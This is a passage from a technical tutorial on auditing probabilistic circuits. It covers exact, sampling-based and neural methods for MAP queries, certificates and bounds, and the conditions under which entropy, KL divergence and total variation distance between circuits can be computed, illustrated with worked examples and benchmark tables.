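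The upper bound for X1 = 1 is therefore 0.6 × (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.558. The part for X1 = 0 can reach at most 0.336, so 0.558 is the bound for the whole circuit. It is too high because it uses X2 = 1 in the first component and X2 = 0 in the second.

The first component has an edge that it uses only when X2 = 0. Any assignment that uses this edge has a probability of at most 0.6 × (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.222. The solver has already found an assignment with probability 0.256 (X1 = 0, X2 = 1), so it can delete the edge without changing the probability of the best assignment. The deletion can only lower the probabilities of the other assignments.

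Without this edge, the first component requires X2 = 1 and the second requires X2 = 0. They no longer overlap, so the node above them is Q-deterministic and can take a maximum instead of an average. This deletion and one other make the whole circuit Q-deterministic. The upper bound falls from 0.558 to 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.378, which is exactly the probability of the best assignment, X1 = 1 and X2 = 1.

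One further pass, from the root down, computes a bound for every edge. At a Q-deterministic node n, the bound for the edge to a child c with weight w is

bound(n, c) = bound(n) − t × (m_n − w × m_c)

Here m_n and m_c are the values the upward pass computed at the two nodes, and t is the smallest product of weights along any path from the root to n. The bound for the deleted edge is 0.558 − 0.42 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.222. At every other kind of node, each edge has the same bound as the node. A node with several parents takes the highest bound among its incoming edges.

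If pruning is not enough, the solver splits the circuit on a query variable. It makes one copy for each value of the variable, fixes the variable to that value in the copy, and joins the copies under a new sum node. This preserves the distribution and makes the new root deterministic. Splitting the three-component example on X1 gives one copy with only A, whose bound is 0.40, and one with B and C, whose bound is 0.27 + 0.24 = 0.51. The new root's bound is the larger of the two, so a single split lowers the upper bound from 0.91 to 0.51, which is the exact answer.

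Each split can double the size of the circuit, so splitting on 50 variables without pruning could multiply it by 2^50. The solver alternates between pruning and splitting, updates both bounds each time, and stops when they meet. The bounds meet at the latest when it has split on every query variable, but the circuit may grow too large before then. In one problem from the EachMovie dataset, pruning removed so much that the final circuit was smaller than the original.

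### How often the exact solvers finish

Choi and colleagues compared their solver with MaxSPN on circuits learned from twenty datasets. The circuits had 16 to 1,556 variables and sizes from about 3,000 to 746,000. They ran ten problems per dataset at each of two query sizes, with a one-hour limit per problem. They also tried two rules for choosing the variable to split on. One favours the variable with the most deleted edges, and the other favours the one whose split would lower the upper bound most. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 200.

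| Query / evidence / summed out | MaxSPN | Prune-and-split, most deleted edges | Prune-and-split, lowest upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 30% / 40% | 124 | 155 | 199 |
| 50% / 20% / 30% | 105 | 146 | 187 |

With the better rule, the solver failed on only one problem at the smaller query size, from the BBC dataset. At the larger size, it finished only three of the ten BBC problems and failed on two problems each from EachMovie and Ad, and one each from DNA and 20 Newsgroups. MaxSPN was faster on easy problems, where both solvers took less than a second. But on Netflix at the smaller query size, MaxSPN took almost six minutes on average, while prune-and-split took under six seconds.

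The two papers' results for MaxSPN differ greatly on some datasets, even with the same proportions of query, evidence and summed-out variables. On Ad, MaxSPN solved 98% of the problems within ten minutes in its developers' tests but none within an hour in the later tests. On Kosarek, it reached the ten-minute limit in the developers' tests but took 1.6 seconds on average in the later ones. The two groups used different algorithms to learn their circuits, so the difficulty depends on the circuit as well as the data. An auditor should therefore run the solver on the circuit in question before concluding that a proof is infeasible.

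Another option is to translate the query into a problem for which good solvers already exist. In *Two Reformulation Approaches to Maximum-A-Posteriori Inference in Sum-Product Networks*, Mauá, Reis and colleagues (2020) translate it into either a MAP problem on a Bayesian network or a mixed-integer linear program, which maximises a linear function subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The mixed-integer program also accepts extra constraints. For example, "at least two danger signs are present" means that the corresponding 0/1 variables must add up to at least 2. Mauá and colleagues describe the results as competitive with the best methods of the time.

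### Bounds from an unfinished run

If an exact solver runs out of time, its upper and lower bounds are still valid, and their ratio limits the possible error for that circuit and query. In the three-component example, max-product's answer has probability 0.40 and the first upper bound is 0.91, so the best state is at most about 2.3 times as probable as the answer.

The worst-case guarantee from Conaty and colleagues is a factor of 3 here. It covers the case where every child of a sum node contributes as much as the largest one, whereas the one-pass bound adds up the children's actual maximum values. The one-pass bound is therefore never looser, and it may be far tighter in a circuit with many sum nodes.

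The upper bound can still be loose. Suppose a product node joins ten independent copies of the three-component example. The best state has probability 0.51^10, or about 0.0012, while the upper bound is 0.91^10, or about 0.39. Even an auditor who has the correct answer could use this bound to prove only that its probability is within a factor of about 330 of the maximum. Removing the gap would take ten splits, one on a variable in each copy.

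An upper bound is enough to answer some questions. If a regulator asks whether any single state has a probability above 1%, the auditor can stop the solver as soon as the upper bound falls below 1%, without knowing which state is most likely.

### A certificate from random samples

Sampling from a circuit is easy. At each sum node, one picks a child at random according to the weights, and at each product node, one follows every child. The same method works with evidence, which changes only the weights. In *Probably Approximately Correct Maximum A Posteriori Inference* (2026), Shorvon, Mallmann-Trenn and Watson introduce PAC-MAP, which uses such samples to search for the best state and certify it. It works for both MAP and marginal MAP.

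The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. If p* is the highest probability of any assignment to the query variables given the evidence, PAC-MAP guarantees that its answer has a probability of at least (1 − ε)p*, except in a fraction δ of runs at most. The procedure is:

1. Draw a random assignment to the query variables, given the evidence.
2. Compute its exact probability, and keep the assignment if it is the best so far. Call the best probability found p.
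3. Stop once the number of draws reaches (1 − ε) ln(1/δ) / p. Otherwise, return to step 1.

Suppose the answer is not good enough, so that p is less than (1 − ε)p*. The rule then lets the procedure stop only after more than ln(1/δ) / p* draws, none of which can have been the best assignment. The chance of missing an assignment with probability p* in m independent draws is (1 − p*)^m, which is at most e^(−m p*), and this bound equals δ when m = ln(1/δ) / p*.

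With ε and δ both at 0.01, the cost depends entirely on p:

| Best probability found | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| 0.51 (the three-component example) | 9 |
| 0.05 | About 91 |
| 0.001 | About 4,600 |
| 0.000001 | About 4.6 million |
| 10^−12 | About 4.6 trillion |

PAC-MAP often finds the best state long before it can certify it. In a small simulation with six binary variables, where the best state had probability 0.104, it found that state after 22 draws but needed 44 to certify it.

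Occasionally the samples prove the result with certainty. No unseen state can be more probable than all the unseen states together, so the procedure can also stop when p reaches (1 − ε) times their total probability. If p is at least as large as that total, the answer is optimal. In the three-component example, a single draw of (0, 1) is enough, because its probability is 0.51 and the other states total 0.49.

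### When sampling is practical

PAC-MAP takes a polynomial number of draws only if the probability of the best state shrinks no faster than polynomially in the number of variables n, for example as 1/n². Many simple models don't meet this condition. If a model consists of independent binary variables that each take their likelier value with probability 0.9, the best state has probability 0.9^n. Certification then takes about 170,000 draws with 100 variables and about 240 trillion with 300, even though the best state is easy to read off the model. The number of draws depends on how spread out the distribution is, and a simple circuit structure does not reduce it.

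Shorvon and colleagues prove that no method that relies only on independent draws can stop sooner and keep the same guarantee. The prefix search of de la Higuera and Oncina, adapted to circuits, uses marginals of partial assignments. It finds every state with probability at least p after computing at most about 2n/p marginals for n binary variables, so it is practical in much the same cases as PAC-MAP, and its answer is exact. PAC-MAP needs fewer evaluations when n is large, but it has a small chance of error.

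A second version of PAC-MAP also examines the neighbours of good candidates. In the experiments, after every 250 draws, it tried each state that differed from a leading candidate in one variable. These checks can improve the answer without weakening the guarantee. A faster stopping rule assumes that probability falls off gradually around the best state, so its certificates are only as reliable as that assumption, which an auditor may be unable to verify.

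If the budget runs out first, the same reasoning still gives a weaker certificate. After M draws, the failure probability for any tolerance ε below 1 − p is

δ = (1 − p / (1 − ε))^M

Suppose the most probable state found in 2.5 million draws has probability one in a million. From this run, the user can report that the state's probability is within 1% of the maximum, with a failure probability of about 8%, or that it is at least half the maximum, with a failure probability of about 0.7%. If the state's probability were one in a billion instead, the first guarantee would be worthless because its failure probability would be 99.7%.

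### How PAC-MAP compares with other methods

Shorvon and colleagues tested both versions on sum-product networks learned from twenty datasets, with ten trials for each setting and at most 2.5 million draws per trial. They ranked the methods by the probability of their answers. The table shows the number of datasets on which each method had the best average rank. Methods can tie, so the rows add up to more than 20.

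| Query / evidence / summed out | Max-product | Argmax-product | PAC-MAP | PAC-MAP with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 80% / 0% | 7 | 15 | 14 | 16 |
| 50% / 50% / 0% | 3 | 18 | 9 | 10 |
| 20% / 50% / 30% | 1 | 14 | 14 | 19 |
| 50% / 30% / 20% | 0 | 14 | 9 | 11 |

PAC-MAP with neighbours did best with few query variables, and argmax-product did best with many. An approximate method based on one of Mauá and colleagues' reformulations never ranked first, although the researchers limited it to five iterations to save time. They did not include exact solvers in the comparison, so the results do not show how often any of these methods found an optimal answer.

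Sampling was also much slower on large problems. On the 500-variable Book dataset, PAC-MAP took about 3.6 hours per query at the smallest query size, while argmax-product took 14 seconds.

PAC-MAP and argmax-product work well together. In another experiment, PAC-MAP started from argmax-product's answer and found a better one in 40% of trials, although some of the gains were small. Argmax-product therefore missed the maximum in at least 40% of these trials, despite its high ranking. When PAC-MAP found no improvement, it could still certify the existing answer.

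Some certificates fell short of the target of 1% for both ε and δ. On the Audio dataset, the shortfall was negligible, with a failure probability of 1.1% at a tolerance of 1%. On MSWeb, which has 294 variables, the researchers could guarantee only a failure probability of 0.34 at a tolerance of 0.25. The answer was certified as at least three quarters as probable as the best one, but the procedure that certified this could be wrong about one time in three. By the formula above, reducing the failure probability to 1% for the same run would require a tolerance of about 0.82, which means the answer might have less than a fifth of the best probability.

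These guarantees apply to discrete variables. For continuous variables, PAC-MAP also needs the assumption that the density does not change too abruptly, because otherwise any number of samples could miss a narrow peak. *Tractable Mode-Finding in Sum-Product Networks with Gaussian Leaves* (Madeira and Mauá) instead adapts expectation-maximisation, a standard technique for fitting mixtures, to find the peaks of a continuous circuit.

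### Fast guesses from neural networks

If a system must answer thousands of queries per second, even one pass through a large circuit may be too slow. Arya, Rahman and Gogate (2024), in *Neural Network Approximators for Marginal MAP in Probabilistic Circuits*, train a neural network to predict the answer. The network takes the values of the evidence variables and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each query variable, which is set to 1 if the number is above 0.5.

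The training needs no solved examples, which would be hard to produce. It draws evidence from the circuit itself and puts the network's outputs into the circuit's leaves. If the output for a variable is 0.8, the leaf for the value 1 receives 0.8 and the leaf for the value 0 receives 0.2. The value at the root is then a smooth function of the outputs, and its derivatives take linear time to compute. Training adjusts the network to raise this value, with a penalty that discourages outputs near 0.5.

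The three-component example shows how this can go wrong. With no evidence, the network outputs a number a for X1 and a number b for X2, and the root has the value

0.40 a(1 − b) + 0.51 (1 − a)b + 0.09 (1 − a)(1 − b)

The highest value is 0.51, at a = 0 and b = 1. But if training starts at a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, small increases in a and small decreases in b both raise the value. These changes lead training to a = 1 and b = 0, the same wrong answer that max-product gives, where the value is 0.40 and every small change lowers it.

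Arya and colleagues tested the method on circuits from 22 datasets at seven query sizes, for a total of 154 comparisons per query type. For marginal MAP, the networks' average score was better than max-product's in 97 comparisons and worse in 46. For MAP, it was better in 88 and worse in 64. The networks also usually beat two other simple methods, but the researchers did not compare them with argmax-product. The networks took about 10 microseconds per answer, compared with 7 milliseconds for max-product. This excludes training time, and each circuit and query size needs a separate network.

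These networks work only for query and evidence sets that the developer fixes before training. A later paper by Arya, Rahman and Gogate, *A Neural Network Approach for Efficiently Answering Most Probable Explanation Queries* (2024), removes this restriction for MAP. Each variable has two inputs, which together indicate whether it is 0, 1 or unknown, so one network can handle any evidence set. A technique called ITSELF keeps training the network on the query being answered, so the answer can improve while the user waits.

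The researchers report that this approach is faster and more accurate than the best approximate methods. In the PAC-MAP experiments, however, ITSELF ranked first on only one of the twenty datasets at the smaller MAP query size and on none at the larger. The PAC-MAP researchers used small networks and only 256 training examples to limit running time, so their test may understate what the method can do, but it suggests that the quality of the answers depends heavily on the training budget.

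Neural solvers provide no upper bound. In *Learning to Condition*, Malhotra, Rahman and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier neural methods for this and instead use a network to guide an exact search. Their work concerns graphical models such as Bayesian networks, but the idea also applies to circuits. If the network only decides which branch to explore first, a poor choice slows the search but cannot invalidate its proof of optimality. But if the network fixes some variables before the search begins, it may rule out the best state, and the search then proves only that its answer is the best of the remaining states.

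### Better guesses without a network

Mei and colleagues also propose a simple extension of max-product called K-best tree. It finds the K most probable combinations of a state and hidden choices, rather than only the top one, evaluates each resulting state on the full circuit and returns the best. In the three-component example, K = 2 is enough. The top two combinations go through A and B, which give the states (1, 0) and (0, 1), and evaluating both on the full circuit correctly selects the second.

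With K = 100, K-best tree matched the best known answer more often, on average across the twenty datasets, than any other approximate method tested. It outperformed argmax-product partly because it was faster. On the circuit for 20 Newsgroups, which was too large for argmax-product, K-best tree matched the best known answer in 972 of 1,000 problems. But on DNA it did so in only 641, compared with 957 for argmax-product. Most methods did worse when more variables had to be summed out, because more combinations of hidden choices then lead to the same answer.

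Starting from a more probable state also speeds up the slower methods, because MaxSPN can discard more regions, prune-and-split can delete more edges, and PAC-MAP can stop sooner. An auditor can therefore run several fast methods first and pass the most probable state they find to a method that provides a bound or a certificate.

### What an audit report should state

Beside any answer to a hard MAP or marginal MAP query, the report should give enough information for someone else to judge and repeat the result:

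- **The query.** List the query variables, the evidence and the summed-out variables, and identify the version of the circuit.
- **The answer's exact probability.** Recompute it on the full circuit, since the score that a solver reports may be something else. Max-product's own score for a state, for example, can be lower than the state's true probability.
- **The upper bound and its type.** Say whether it is proven or probabilistic, or that there is none. For a solver that ran out of time, give both bounds and their ratio.
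- **The terms of any certificate.** Give ε, δ, the number of draws, the random seed and any smoothness assumption.
- **The methods that failed.** If an exact solver timed out, name it and give the time limit.

A report should call an answer "the most likely combination of diseases" only if it is a proven optimum. If the answer came from max-product or a neural network on a circuit without the required determinism, the report should call it "the most likely combination that we found".

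The risk of failure accumulates when an audit involves many queries. If 50 independent runs each have a 1% chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is nearly 40%. The auditor can keep the overall risk below 1% by setting δ to 0.0002 for each run. This less than doubles the number of draws, which grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

The report should also include how much the answer matters. In a model with hundreds of variables, the most likely state may have a probability of only 10^−20, and many other states may be almost as likely. Even if it is proven to be the most likely state, it may not be typical of the patients the model describes.

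## Measuring entropy and comparing two circuits

An auditor may need to know how uncertain a model is, how strongly two groups of its variables depend on each other, or how much a retrained model differs from the old one. Like a marginal, each of these quantities is a sum over all states, but its terms contain logarithms, ratios or absolute differences, which the pass for marginals cannot handle. Determinism, compatibility or both make most of these sums easy to compute. The main exception is total variation distance, which is hard to compute exactly even between two models in which all variables are independent. Random sampling still gives a good estimate of it for any two sum-product networks.

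### Writing a query as a chain of operations

The KL divergence from a distribution p to a distribution q is

KL(p, q) = Σ_x p(x) ln(p(x) / q(x))

To compute the Kullback-Leibler divergence between p and q, one divides p by q, takes the logarithm, multiplies by p and sums over all states. A query built from such steps is a *compositional query*. Vergari and colleagues treat each step before the summation as an operation that turns circuits into another circuit. The summation takes one pass if the last circuit is smooth and decomposable, so every earlier step must produce a suitable input for the next without making the circuit too large. Once the conditions for each operation are known, one can analyse a new query by working backwards from the last step to find which conditions the original circuits must meet.

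The table lists the operations, assuming that all inputs are smooth and decomposable.

| Operation | Further property needed | Size of the result | Without that property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of p and q | None | Sum of the two sizes | Not applicable |
| Product p × q | Compatible | Up to the product of the two sizes | #P-hard |
| Whole-number power p^n | Structured decomposable | Up to the n-th power of the size | #P-hard |
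| Any real power, such as 1/p or √p | Deterministic | Proportional to the size | #P-hard |
| Quotient p / q | Compatible, with q deterministic | Up to the product of the two sizes | #P-hard |
| Logarithm of p | Deterministic | Proportional to the size | #P-hard |
| Exponential of p | p is a weighted sum of single variables | Proportional to the size | #P-hard |

Summing two circuits requires no further property, but the resulting circuit is usually not deterministic. Converting it into a deterministic circuit is NP-hard, even if both inputs are deterministic and compatible.

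The list is short because an operation can work node by node only if it has a rule that breaks up products or sums, such as ln(ab) = ln a + ln b. Vergari and colleagues prove that the only continuous functions with such a rule are linear functions, powers, logarithms and exponentials.

### Why products need compatibility

At two sum nodes, multiplication pairs every child of one with every child of the other:

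(Σ_i w_i N_i) × (Σ_j v_j M_j) = Σ_i Σ_j w_i v_j (N_i × M_j)

At two product nodes that split the variables in the same way, it pairs the factors that cover the same variables:

N1(X1) N2(X2, X3) × M1(X1) M2(X2, X3) = (N1 × M1)(X1) × (N2 × M2)(X2, X3)

The result is again decomposable, and the same two steps repeat down to the leaves. Suppose the second circuit instead separates {X1, X2} from X3. Its first factor shares X1 with N1 and X2 with N2, and its second factor shares X3 with N2. The four factors cannot be grouped into two parts that share no variables, so the sum over states no longer splits.

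This calculation does not depend on determinism. Multiplying the three-component example by itself gives nine pairs of components. The pair of B and C, for instance, contributes 0.3 × 0.3 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.0666. The nine contributions add up to 0.4282, which matches the direct calculation 0.40² + 0.51² + 0.09².

Repeated multiplication makes circuits grow quickly. The tenth power of a circuit with 1,000 edges could have up to about 10^30 edges. Vergari and colleagues prove that, unless P equals NP, no method can run in time polynomial in both the circuit's size and the exponent. When a distribution is raised to a high power, its most likely states dominate the sum over all states, so a fast method would solve problems much like MAP.

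### Why logarithms need determinism

At a product node, ln(N × M) = ln N + ln M. The two terms cover different variables, so the algorithm restores smoothness by multiplying each term by a node that equals 1 wherever the other factor is non-zero.

A sum node has no such rule unless only one child, N_i, is non-zero, in which case the logarithm of the sum is ln w_i + ln N_i. In the three-component example, B and C contribute 0.27 and 0.24 to the state (0, 1). The logarithm of their total is ln 0.51, or −0.67. Their separate logarithms are −1.31 and −1.43, and neither these nor their sum equals −0.67. Square roots and reciprocals have the same limitation.

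Shannon entropy, −Σ p ln p, is the simplest query that uses a logarithm. In a deterministic circuit, computing it only requires multiplying each child of a sum node by its own logarithm, so it takes linear time and does not require structured decomposability.

### KL divergence step by step

The analysis of KL divergence starts from the last operation:

1. The final summation needs a smooth and decomposable circuit.
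2. That circuit is the product of p and ln(p / q), so these two must be compatible.
3. The logarithm keeps the way its input splits the variables, but the input, p / q, must be deterministic.
4. The quotient is the product of p and 1/q. The reciprocal needs q to be deterministic, and the product needs p and q to be compatible. The quotient is deterministic if p is deterministic too.

KL divergence is therefore tractable if both circuits are deterministic and compatible with each other, and computing it takes time at most proportional to the product of their sizes. In Vergari and colleagues' tests on learned circuits, the product of two deterministic circuits was usually only slightly larger than the larger input. The slowest KL calculation, on the DNA dataset, took about 65 seconds and produced a circuit with more than three million edges. A specialised program took about 220 seconds on the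 same problem, although it was faster on smaller ones.

An auditor should also check how a tool treats impossible states. If p gives positive probability to a state that q rules out, the KL divergence from p to q is infinite. The proofs in Vergari and colleagues' preprint avoid this by summing only over states that both circuits allow. Suppose q is the three-component example, and p has the same marginals but makes X1 and X2 independent. Then p gives (1, 1) a probability of 0.204 and q gives it zero, so the divergence is infinite, but the restricted sum is only 0.052.

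To detect the problem, the auditor can compute how much of p's probability lies on states to which q assigns zero probability. This takes one more product, of p and a copy of q with every non-zero leaf value and weight set to 1. If q is deterministic, the copy equals 1 wherever q is non-zero and 0 elsewhere.

### What happens when a circuit is not deterministic

In the other direction, from the example to the independent distribution, the KL divergence is finite:

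| State (X1, X2) | Example, p | Independent, q | p ln(p / q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.40 | 0.196 | 0.285 |
| (0, 1) | 0.51 | 0.306 | 0.261 |
| (0, 0) | 0.09 | 0.294 | −0.107 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.204 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.439 |

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The two circuits are compatible, but the three-component example is not deterministic. If we run the algorithm for deterministic circuits anyway, multiplying each component only by its own logarithm, A contributes 0.285, B contributes −0.102 and C contributes −0.154. The total is 0.029, which would make X1 and X2 look almost independent.

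The error has an exact meaning. Let r_i(x) be the probability that component i generated the state x. The component's share of p(x) is r_i(x) p(x), so the algorithm computes

Σ_x Σ_i r_i(x) p(x) ln(r_i(x) p(x) / q(x)) = KL(p, q) + Σ_x p(x) Σ_i r_i(x) ln r_i(x)

The last term is minus the average uncertainty that remains about the component once we know the state. At (1, 0), the entropy is zero because only A is possible. At (0, 1), B has probability 0.53 and C has 0.47, so the entropy is 0.691. At (0, 0), the probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3, and the entropy is 0.637. The average is 0.51 × 0.691 + 0.09 × 0.637 = 0.410, which is the difference between 0.439 and 0.029.

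If we merge B and C into one component, as in the discussion of max-product, the circuit becomes deterministic and the same algorithm returns 0.439. A reader cannot detect the mistake from the value 0.029 alone. Some implementations would instead multiply the whole circuit by the faulty logarithm and return −0.251, which is visibly wrong because a KL divergence is never negative.

### Conditions for the common entropies and divergences

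The next table applies the method to other queries, again assuming smooth and decomposable circuits. The last column gives the hardness if the circuits lack one of the listed properties.

| Query | Formula | Sufficient conditions | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | −Σ p ln p | Deterministic | coNP-hard |
| Cross entropy | −Σ p ln q | Compatible, q deterministic | #P-hard |
| KL divergence | Σ p ln(p / q) | Compatible, both deterministic | #P-hard |
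| Mutual information between groups X and Y | KL divergence from p(x, y) to p(x) p(y) | Structured decomposable and deterministic, and still deterministic after summing out either group | coNP-hard |
| Rényi entropy, order α = 2, 3, … | ln(Σ p^α) / (1 − α) | Structured decomposable | #P-hard |
| Rényi entropy, other positive orders | Same | Deterministic | #P-hard |
| Rényi divergence, order α = 2, 3, … | ln(Σ p^α q^(1−α)) / (α − 1) | Compatible, p structured decomposable, q deterministic | #P-hard |
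| Rényi divergence, other orders | Same | Compatible, both deterministic | #P-hard |
| Cauchy–Schwarz divergence | −ln(Σ pq / √(Σ p² × Σ q²)) | Compatible, both structured decomposable | #P-hard |
| Squared loss | Σ (p − q)² | Compatible, both structured decomposable | #P-hard |

These conditions follow the published paper by Vergari and colleagues, with clarifications from the proofs in the preprint. For cross entropy, the published text lists determinism as a requirement for both circuits, but the table and the proof require it only for q. For squared loss and Cauchy–Schwarz divergence, the published table lists only compatibility, but the theorems also require each circuit to be structured decomposable because the formulas contain p² and q². This matters if one circuit is a mixture of fully factorized distributions, because such a mixture is compatible even with circuits that are hard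 to square. For Rényi entropy of other orders, the preprint's hardness proof uses order −1, so it does not by itself establish hardness for every positive order.

Mutual information needs an extra condition because it involves three distributions, the joint and two marginals, and summing out variables can destroy determinism, as it did with the component variable H in the three-component example. The true mutual information between H and the pair (X1, X2) is 0.679. An algorithm that assumed determinism still held would return 1.089, the full entropy of H, which would be correct only if X1 and X2 always determined H. When both groups of variables are small, listing their marginal probabilities avoids all these conditions.

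The table does not include Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. Ciotinga and Choi say in passing that it is tractable for compatible, deterministic circuits and credit Vergari and colleagues, whose list of divergences does not include it. Computing it requires the logarithm of the average, and averaging two deterministic circuits usually destroys determinism, so the rules above do not provide an algorithm.

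### Why these queries are hard

A single construction in the preprint proves several of the hardness results. It starts with a logical formula made of clauses and gives each clause its own copy of every variable. It then builds two circuits over all the copies:

- β equals 1 if all copies of each variable agree, and 0 otherwise.
- γ equals 1 if every clause is true of its own copies, and 0 otherwise.

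Both circuits are small, deterministic and structured decomposable. However, β groups the copies by variable and γ groups them by clause, so the two circuits are not compatible. A state at which both circuits equal 1 encodes a solution of the formula.

The formula "(x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x2)" has two solutions. Its four copies have 16 joint states. β equals 1 at four of them, γ equals 1 at nine, and both equal 1 at two. The sum of β × γ over all states is therefore 2, the number of solutions. In general, a fast algorithm for multiplying incompatible circuits and summing the result could count the solutions of any formula, which is #P-hard. The same cross term appears in squared loss and Cauchy–Schwarz divergence.

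For entropy, the proof adds β and γ. The total over all states is 4 + 9 = 13, so after normalisation the two solutions have probability 2/13 each and nine other states have 1/13 each. The entropy is

ln 13 − (2 × 2 × ln 2) / 13 = 2.352

If the formula had no solutions, every possible state would have the same probability, and the entropy would be ln T, where T is the total. Each solution lowers the entropy by (2 ln 2) / T. Since T is easy to compute, a fast algorithm for entropy would decide whether a formula is unsatisfiable, which is coNP-hard. With enough digits, the entropy would also give the number of solutions.

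KL divergence and cross entropy can be hard to compute even when the two circuits are compatible. The proof uses the problem of counting the ways to split a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. It takes p to be uniform and q to be a mixture of a uniform distribution and one product of single-variable leaves, whose values are exponentials of large numbers. Even a mixture of two components can therefore make the logarithm hard.

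### Exact answers and bounds without determinism

On a non-deterministic circuit, the linear-time algorithm for entropy can return the wrong value, but that value is still an upper bound because it is the entropy of the state and the hidden choices together. Rényi entropy of order 2 gives a lower bound on Shannon entropy and needs only structured decomposability. In the three-component example, the upper bound is 1.337, the lower bound is −ln 0.4282 = 0.848, and the true entropy is 0.927.

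For KL divergence, the faulty algorithm's answer is instead a lower bound if q is deterministic, because its error is never positive. Rényi divergence of order 2 is an upper bound, and p need not be deterministic. The KL divergence from the example to the independent distribution therefore lies between 0.029 and 0.527. A report can state this interval as proven, although 0.029 alone would be misleading.

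Squared loss and Cauchy–Schwarz divergence can also be computed exactly without determinism. In this comparison, they are 0.166 and 0.246. Each is zero if and only if the two distributions are identical, so either one is an exact test of equality for compatible, structured decomposable circuits.

A small squared loss does not mean that two distributions are close, though. In the earlier example, a new version of a model restricts 21 fair coins to an even number of heads. This makes half of all outcomes impossible, but the squared loss is 2^−21, or about 0.0000005, because every individual probability is tiny. Cauchy–Schwarz divergence divides out this scale and equals 0.347.

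### Total variation distance

The total variation distance between p and q is half the sum of their absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_x |p(x) − q(x)|

The total variation distance between p and q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If an auditor can show that it is below 0.01, then every event's probability differs by less than 0.01 between p and q. The three-component example and the independent distribution differ by 0.204 on each of the four states, so the distance, which is half the sum of these differences, is 0.408. The event "exactly one of X1 and X2 is 1" reaches this maximum, with probabilities of 0.91 and 0.502 respectively.

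Total variation distance is hard to compute exactly even for very simple circuits. Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Total Variation Distance for Product Distributions is #P-Complete* that computing it is #P-complete for two distributions over independent binary variables. A circuit for such a distribution is a single product of leaves. It is smooth, decomposable and deterministic, and compatible with any other smooth and decomposable circuit over the same variables, so the problem stays #P-hard even for circuits with all these properties. By contrast, the KL divergence between two such distributions is the sum of the KL divergences for the individual variables.

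The proof encodes the problem of counting how many subsets of a list of whole numbers have a given product. For the list 2, 3, 6 and the target product 6, the encoding uses three coins whose odds of heads are 2, 3 and 6, so they show heads with probabilities 2/3, 3/4 and 6/7. The probability of any outcome is 1/84 times the product of the numbers whose coins show heads. The subsets with product 6, {6} and {2, 3}, correspond to the two outcomes with probability 6/84.

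The proof counts these outcomes using two total variation distances. The first compares the coins with fair coins, plus an extra variable that sets a threshold, and equals the total amount by which outcomes exceed 6/84. The second includes another variable, slightly biased in opposite directions in the two distributions. This variable adds a small known amount for each outcome at exactly 6/84 and leaves the rest of the total unchanged, so the difference between the two distances gives the count.

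If the circuits are deterministic and compatible, one can at least bound the distance. Let b be the sum of √(p(x) q(x)) over all states, which is tractable for such circuits. The distance is between 1 − b and √(1 − b²). When the version of the example with B and C merged is compared with the independent distribution, b is 0.838, so the distance is between 0.162 and 0.546.

### Estimating total variation by sampling

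Sampling gives a much narrower range and needs only smoothness and decomposability. As Feng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Computing Total Variation Distance Between Mixtures of Product Distributions*, explain, the distance is an average over states drawn from p:

TV(p, q) = average of max(0, 1 − q(x) / p(x))

One draws a state from p, evaluates both circuits there and records the value in the formula. In the example, the value is 0.51 at (1, 0), 0.40 at (0, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), so the average is 0.40 × 0.51 + 0.51 × 0.40 = 0.408.

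Every recorded value lies between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) draws are enough to estimate the true distance to within ε with a failure probability of at most δ. With ε and δ both at 0.01, that is about 26,500 draws, however many variables the model has. The method is less reliable for KL divergence, because ln(p / q) has no upper limit and a few rare states may contribute most of the total.

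An estimate of the total variation distance also helps to bound KL divergence from below, because KL divergence is at least twice the square of that distance (Pinsker's inequality). In the example, this raises the lower bound from 0.029 to 0.333.

An auditor who needs only a yes-or-no answer can use a closeness tester, which distinguishes identical distributions from ones more than ε apart. A *tolerant* tester distinguishes distances of at most ε1 from distances of at least ε2. Pote and Meel study testers for circuits in *Testing Probabilistic Circuits*. The sampling estimate above already provides a tolerant tester. To separate distances below 0.01 from those above 0.05, the estimate must be within 0.02 of the true distance, which takes about 6,600 draws for a 1% failure probability.

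Testing whether the two distributions are identical takes even fewer draws. If the distance is greater than ε, then p(x) exceeds q(x) on states with a total probability greater than ε under p. An auditor can therefore draw states from p and check whether the two circuits disagree on any of them. If the distance is greater than 0.01, 461 draws have at least a 99% chance of finding a disagreement. A disagreement larger than rounding error proves that the distributions differ, but it does not show by how much.

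Two circuits can be a small distance apart and still differ greatly, in relative terms, on the probability of a rare event. For example, the probability of a dangerous drug reaction could rise from 0.0005 to 0.005 even if the estimated distance is only 0.005. If the auditor knows which event matters and that event fixes only a few variables, comparing its marginal in the two circuits directly is better.

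### Approximating very small distances

An error of 0.01 is useless if the distance may be one in a billion. *Relative* approximation instead keeps the error below a chosen percentage of the true distance. *Computational Explorations of Total Variation Distance* (2024) gives the standard definition of a randomised scheme, which must return a value within a factor of 1 + ε of the true distance with probability at least 1 − δ, for any ε and δ.

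*A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance* (2022) gave the first such scheme, for independent variables. In May 2026, Feng and colleagues extended the approach to mixtures of independent components, but the running time grows exponentially with the number of components. With 100 binary variables and two components in each mixture, the running-time bound for a 10% error is already about 10^16 steps. *On Deterministically Computing Total Variation Distance via Zonotope Compression* (Fu, 2026) made the scheme deterministic, but its running time still grows exponentially with the number of components.

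Bhattacharyya, Cormode and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation through Domain Reduction*, removed the exponential growth, extended the result to circuits, and verified their proofs in the proof checker Lean. Both circuits must be smooth and decomposable, and all their product nodes must follow one shared tree of splits, called a v-tree. Neither has to be deterministic.

For mixtures, the algorithm adds one variable at a time:

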